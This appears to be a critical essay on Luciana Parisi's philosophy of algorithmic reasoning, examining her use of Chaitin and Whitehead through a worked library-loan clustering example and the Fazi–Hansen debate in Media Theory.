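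Parisi has a point here, because an algorithm can follow its rules exactly and still arrive at something that its axioms do not imply. The program's instructions determine everything it does, including when it adopts the conjecture, but the step from billions of cases to all cases is not a valid deduction, and its conclusion could be false. Most logicians would call this step induction from computed cases. Parisi avoids the word only by tying induction to the physical world, describing it here as "biophysically driven" reasoning.

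### Where do the new rules come from?

A more familiar example is a program that learns from data, such as a spam filter that starts with no list of suspicious words and adjusts a weight for each word as people mark messages as spam. After ten thousand messages, it applies a rule that its programmer did not write and probably could not have guessed. The rule depends on both the program and the messages, which fits Parisi's statement that patterns come from a "synthetic relation between algorithms and data". The inequality still holds, because the messages are part of the input.

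But Parisi also says that this dynamic "operates within the data environment itself", and the spam filter example does not support this. The filter learned from the people who wrote and marked the messages, just as the program for Huang and Park's lattice roof drew on tests of bent wood. If the data environment includes everything that arrives from outside, much of the content of new rules comes from the world, and the only remaining contrast with material computation is where the data come from. If the environment is closed, a program can still test and recombine what it has, as in the Goldbach example, but the amount of information it can add is strictly limited.

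Parisi's 2015 essay makes it harder for her to choose the open version. In it, she insists on separating Chaitin's randomness from what she calls the interactive paradigm, in which programs adapt to input from their surroundings, because she thinks this paradigm mainly serves preemptive power. But learning from new messages is this kind of interaction, so the most convincing explanation of how an algorithm acquires rules that nobody wrote relies on the paradigm she wanted to leave to her opponents.

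Parisi could rightly reply that K(x) is a poor measure of novelty. A random string has the highest complexity but is useless. The complete list of theorems that follow from Euclid's axioms contains hardly more information than the axioms, since a short program can generate it, yet geometers have discovered a great deal in two thousand years. If such discoveries count as new, a closed data environment can produce something new, but so can deduction, and Parisi would have to give up the contrast she began with.

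## In what sense do algorithms reason, and where does the idea stand in Parisi's work?

Deduction can also lead to discoveries, so novelty alone cannot show that algorithms reason in a way of their own. Parisi therefore turns to the British mathematician and metaphysician Alfred North Whitehead in the closing pages of her chapter in Hörl and Burton's collection. She uses his 1929 books *Process and Reality* and *The Function of Reason* to argue that algorithms develop ends while they run.

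### Prehension and purpose

Whitehead thought that the world consists of events, the smallest of which he called actual entities. Each actual entity takes up what earlier events have left behind, forms it into a unity and then perishes, becoming material for later events. He called each act of taking something up a prehension, and thought most prehensions were unconscious.

In a physical prehension, an actual entity takes up an earlier one. In a conceptual prehension, it takes up what Whitehead called an eternal object, a possibility that other events could share, such as a shade of red or a shape. The past acts on an entity as an efficient cause, and the entity also has a final cause, the aim that guides how it combines what it has received.

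Parisi applies this scheme to algorithms. An algorithm prehends data physically when it records and stores them, and conceptually when it forms a pattern or rule from them that changes what it does next. She says that this adds "a level of finality to the physical order", meaning that an end takes shape during the processing and directs what follows. Her version of conceptual prehension is close to ordinary generalisation and does not involve eternal objects.

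Parisi takes the idea that "the purpose of reason is to revise its premises" from Whitehead's *The Function of Reason*. Whitehead distinguishes practical reason, which finds a method that works and keeps to it, from speculative reason, which looks for reasons beyond any method. This distinction is awkward for Parisi because an algorithm is a method in the strictest sense. But Whitehead also credits the Greeks with discovering that speculation can be orderly, because people can check a bold hypothesis for consistency and compare it with experience. A program that forms hypotheses, tests them and changes its own rules might have a claim to this orderly kind of reason.

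### A program that sorts library loans

An invented example can illustrate Parisi's terms. Suppose a library has six records of how many days people kept a book: 2, 4, 6, 8, 20 and 22. A program has to divide them into two groups. It takes the first two numbers as centres, puts each record with the nearer centre, replaces each centre with the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

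| Round | Centres | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 2 / 4, 6, 8, 20, 22 |
| 2 | 2 and 12 | 2, 4, 6 / 8, 20, 22 |
| 3 | 4 and 16.7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 / 20, 22 |
| 4 | 5 and 21 | 2, 4, 6, 8 / 20, 22 |

The boundary lies halfway between the last two centres, at 13 days. The program now applies it as a rule and sends a reminder to anyone who keeps a book longer. Then somebody returns a book after 14 days. This loan joins the long group and lowers its average to about 18.7 days, so the boundary drops to about 11.8. A borrower who has had a book for 12 days now gets a reminder that she would not have received before.

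In Parisi's terms, the program prehends the six numbers physically when it reads them and conceptually when it groups them. Nobody wrote the 13-day rule, but it directs how the program handles later records, and those records can change the rule. This matches her statement that "initial conditions" in computation can change as an algorithm processes data.

But the library, not the program, decided whether to send reminders, how many groups to use, and whether the length of a loan matters. A programmer could write another program to choose the number of groups, but she would have to give it a standard for choosing. The example therefore shows an algorithm revising a rule, but not setting a goal of its own.

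In a note, Parisi suggests that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's idea of abduction might explain the process in more detail. Abduction starts from a surprising fact and proposes a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. A librarian might notice that the first six records show no returns between the eighth day and the twentieth, and guess that some borrowers are students who keep their books until an essay is due. The sorting program finds the same gap but doesn't generate a hypothesis to explain it. A diagnostic program comes closer to abduction when it searches for faults that would explain a car's symptoms.

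Peirce separates abduction from both deduction and induction, so it would give Parisi the third kind of inference she is looking for. A critic could also check whether a particular program reasons abductively, which is hard to do with prehension. But Parisi says only that "it may be possible" to explain her view in terms of abduction. She would also have to say how a program tests its hypotheses, since for Peirce abduction only proposes them.

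### Does plywood reason too?

For Whitehead, every actual entity prehends, including the events that make up a stone. Prehension therefore can't distinguish algorithms as reasoners, so Parisi's case has to rest on algorithms having ends. But she also writes that "any actuality has its own immediate finality", which is a correct reading of Whitehead. The events in Menges's plywood then have ends too, and by this standard the wood reasons just as the software does. Parisi can hardly accept this, given her objection to material computation.

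Whitehead would probably answer that it is a matter of degree. He thought that inorganic events mostly pass on what they receive from the past unchanged, while living things introduce more that is new. A computer's memory would rank very low on this scale, because engineers design it to return stored data unchanged. Parisi could reply that the novelty belongs to the algorithm and not to the circuits, but then she would have to explain what kind of thing an algorithm is.

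Parisi calls algorithms actualities and "self-constituting composites of data". But in Whitehead's system, as she notes, an actual entity perishes as soon as it is complete. The library program keeps running after its boundary moves from 13 days to 11.8. Only what Whitehead calls a society, a group of actual entities that share a character and pass it on, can last and change in this way. Stones, bodies and computers are all societies. The written procedure is different, because it could run on many machines or on none, and it seems more like a possibility than an event.

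A society has no aim beyond those of its members, except perhaps where one series of events dominates the others. Whitehead explains the mind of an animal in roughly this way. Parisi says that in an aggregation of actual entities "certain actualities become dominant over others", but she does not say what would be dominant in an algorithm. The sorting program runs in small steps, and no single step has the grouping as its aim.

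Parisi also insists that algorithmic prehension is neither conscious nor affective. Whitehead would accept that it is not conscious. The denial of affect is harder to reconcile with his account, because he usually calls a prehension that takes something up a "feeling", and he thinks every feeling has some manner, such as attraction or aversion. He means much less by this than human emotion, but he does not allow for prehension without any affective side. Parisi wants to exclude affect because, following Massumi, she thinks power now works through it. She could have said only that programs form rules without feeling anything, which most programmers already believe.

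### The dispute in *Media Theory*

A recent exchange in the journal *Media Theory* concerns several of the same problems. It began with Díaz Alva (2023), in *Technics and Contingency*, who asked whether computers produce anything new by themselves or only through users, errors and surroundings. He compared two philosophers of media who both draw on Whitehead, M. Beatrice Fazi and Mark Hansen. Fazi had written the essay "Do Algorithms Have Fun?" (2014) with Parisi. In a passage that Díaz Alva quotes, the two of them call indeterminacy "part and parcel of a determinate actual occasion/algorithm". ("Actual occasion" is another of Whitehead's names for an actual entity.)

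Fazi developed the idea in her book *Contingent Computation* (2018). She starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that certain formal systems leave some truths unprovable and Turing's proof that some problems are incomputable. In her view, computing breaks an infinite quantity into discrete steps but can never exhaust it. This infinity plays the role of Whitehead's eternal objects, so running a program involves something indeterminate even when the program follows its instructions exactly. Unlike Parisi's argument, hers doesn't depend on the claim that the output is always bigger than the input.

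The library program is a difficult case for Fazi, however, because it is certain to stop. There are only 64 ways to assign six records to two groups, and each round either leaves the grouping unchanged or reduces the total squared distance between the records and their centres, so the program can never return to an earlier grouping. Nobody can decide whether certain other programs halt, but it is unclear why this should make anything about the library's program indeterminate.

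Fazi (2024) discusses generative AI in *Machines That Create*. She argues that all computation is generative because every computational process brings itself into being. In this sense, a pocket calculator would be as generative as ChatGPT. But she doesn't take ChatGPT's success as confirmation of her theory. She describes machine learning as inductive and concerned with contingencies outside computation, and says generative AI can also be seen this way, since some image generators work with noise. She is less concerned with whether machines create as people do than with what creation is.

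Hansen responded to Díaz Alva in *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself* (2024), where he criticises Fazi's earlier work. He objects that she separates the conceptual side of computation from the physical side, although Whitehead says that "No actual entity is devoid of either pole". For Hansen, each computation is a concrete act that depends on its data, hardware and electricity. Many such acts together form the larger operations people call computing, which are societies in Whitehead's sense. He thinks the incomputable as a purely formal matter is an abstraction from these acts, and that Fazi mistakes it for something real in its own right.

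Díaz Alva had proposed that the two views complement each other, with Hansen explaining how media such as sensors add to the data from which new events arise, and Fazi explaining what is new in computing's own operations. Hansen accepts the formal side only as one part of a larger process. This is a more convincing reading of Whitehead, because the two poles belong to a single event and do not work separately. But Hansen goes beyond Whitehead in claiming that determination from outside comes first, and he rejects eternal objects as Whitehead conceived them. A defender of Fazi could accept Hansen's point about the two poles without accepting these further claims.

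Hansen does not discuss Parisi in his reply. According to Díaz Alva, Hansen's earlier book *Feed-Forward* (2015) lists her with Massumi and others who, in Hansen's view, pay too much attention to the event coming into being and too little to the world it inherits.

The objection to Fazi would be weaker against Parisi in one respect, because she gives algorithms physical prehensions and says that patterns come from the algorithms' relation to data. It would still undermine her claim that the whole process stays within the data environment. If hardware and electricity are part of every act of computing, she can still say that material alone doesn't explain computation, but she can't separate computation from material as sharply as she would like.

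The objection also affects Parisi's account of ends. In Whitehead's system, an entity receives its first aim from God and can then modify it. Hansen replaces God with the world that earlier events have left behind. Neither account has an entity invent its aim from nothing. Likewise, the library gave the program the aim of finding two groups, and the program made that aim more definite by settling on 13 days. Parisi calls computational reason "semi-autonomous", and this would be a reasonable meaning for the word, but it is far from her statement that an actuality "above all serves itself".

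### From prehension to negative machines

Parisi had been using Whitehead for years before the chapter. Monoskop's list of her publications includes "Symbiotic Architecture: Prehending Digitality" (2009) and an article on "soft thought" written with Stamatia Portanova (2011). Whitehead is her main philosophical source in *Contagious Architecture* (2013). She argues there that algorithms in design are a mode of thought in their own right, with forms of abstraction beyond human cognition and control, and she already uses Chaitin's work to support the idea.

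Parisi's 2015 essay on instrumental reason begins with financial trading, where programs act within milliseconds while a person needs at least a second to recognise and react to a danger. This is a better example of processing that people cannot follow than anything in the 2017 chapter, although speed alone doesn't make it reasoning. The essay ends with a "purposeless and automated intelligence", whereas the chapter gives algorithms final causes. The two positions are compatible if she only ever rejected ends fixed in advance, and the 2015 essay does say that automated thought can "express ends" different from those of organic thought. But in the essay, lacking a purpose was part of what made this intelligence alien, while the chapter treats having one as the mark of its independence. The change comes with her use of Whitehead, whom she does not cite in 2015.

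Whitehead is again missing from *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality* (2019). Parisi keeps her phrase "experimental axiomatics" and the mistaken claim about output, but replaces prehension with ideas from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and the American philosopher John Dewey. For Brouwer, a mathematical statement becomes true only when somebody constructs a proof of it. Parisi compares this with a computation whose result nobody knows until the program has run. Brouwer is an odd source for a theory of machine reasoning, because he thought of mathematics as an activity of the mind and distrusted formal systems. But later logicians showed that constructive proofs correspond closely to programs, so the comparison is better supported than his own views would suggest.

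Dewey helps Parisi more. He describes thinking as an inquiry that begins in doubt, uses data to find something out, and may change its aims along the way. This avoids the worst problem with prehension, because a stone does not inquire. But Parisi then has to show that machines doubt, and her examples do not.

One of Parisi's examples is Fito Segrera's *1 & N Chairs* (2017), an installation that connects a wooden chair to a camera, image-recognition software and the internet. She finds doubt in the randomness that leads the software to identify objects that are not there, but a random choice can produce an error without any doubt. Another example is a video installation by Zach Blas and Jemima Wyman about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew after a day. Their Tay has a body and complains about how people exploit female AI assistants. Parisi writes that the chatbot "comes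 to doubt what she is instructed to learn", but this Tay is a character in an artwork, so her doubts are not evidence of how a chatbot works.

In *Critical Computation*, another article from 2019, Parisi writes that since the 1980s computing systems "have crucially shifted" towards an inductive method of learning from data. In the 2017 chapter she had denied that induction could explain what computation has become. The article presents the shift as part of the history of computing itself, which brings her closer to Hörl. He later co-edited the volume containing *Artificial Critique* (2021), in which Parisi returned to critique and computing.

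Race and colonialism become more prominent in Parisi's work from 2020. Monoskop lists an article on "recursive colonialism" written with Ezekiel Dixon-Román, an issue of the journal *e-flux* on related themes, and a piece on Black feminist tools and critique with the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva. By 2023 Parisi was a professor in Duke University's literature programme, which Hansen chairs. The title of *Aimless Automata and Inhuman Techno-materiality* (2023) recalls the purposeless intelligence she wrote about in 2015 more than the final causes she wrote about in 2017. That September she gave a talk that the University of Sheffield describes as part of a forthcoming book, *Automating Philosophy*.

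The talk was based on *Recursive philosophy and negative machines* (2022), in which Parisi argues that philosophy and automation "must transform their self-determining axiomatics" to make room for what she calls the heretic activities of machine propositions. She still thinks that axioms can change and that machines may contribute something foreign to existing thought. But in 2017 she used self-determination to argue that an algorithm is more than someone's instrument, and now she treats self-determination as something that both machines and philosophers have to change.
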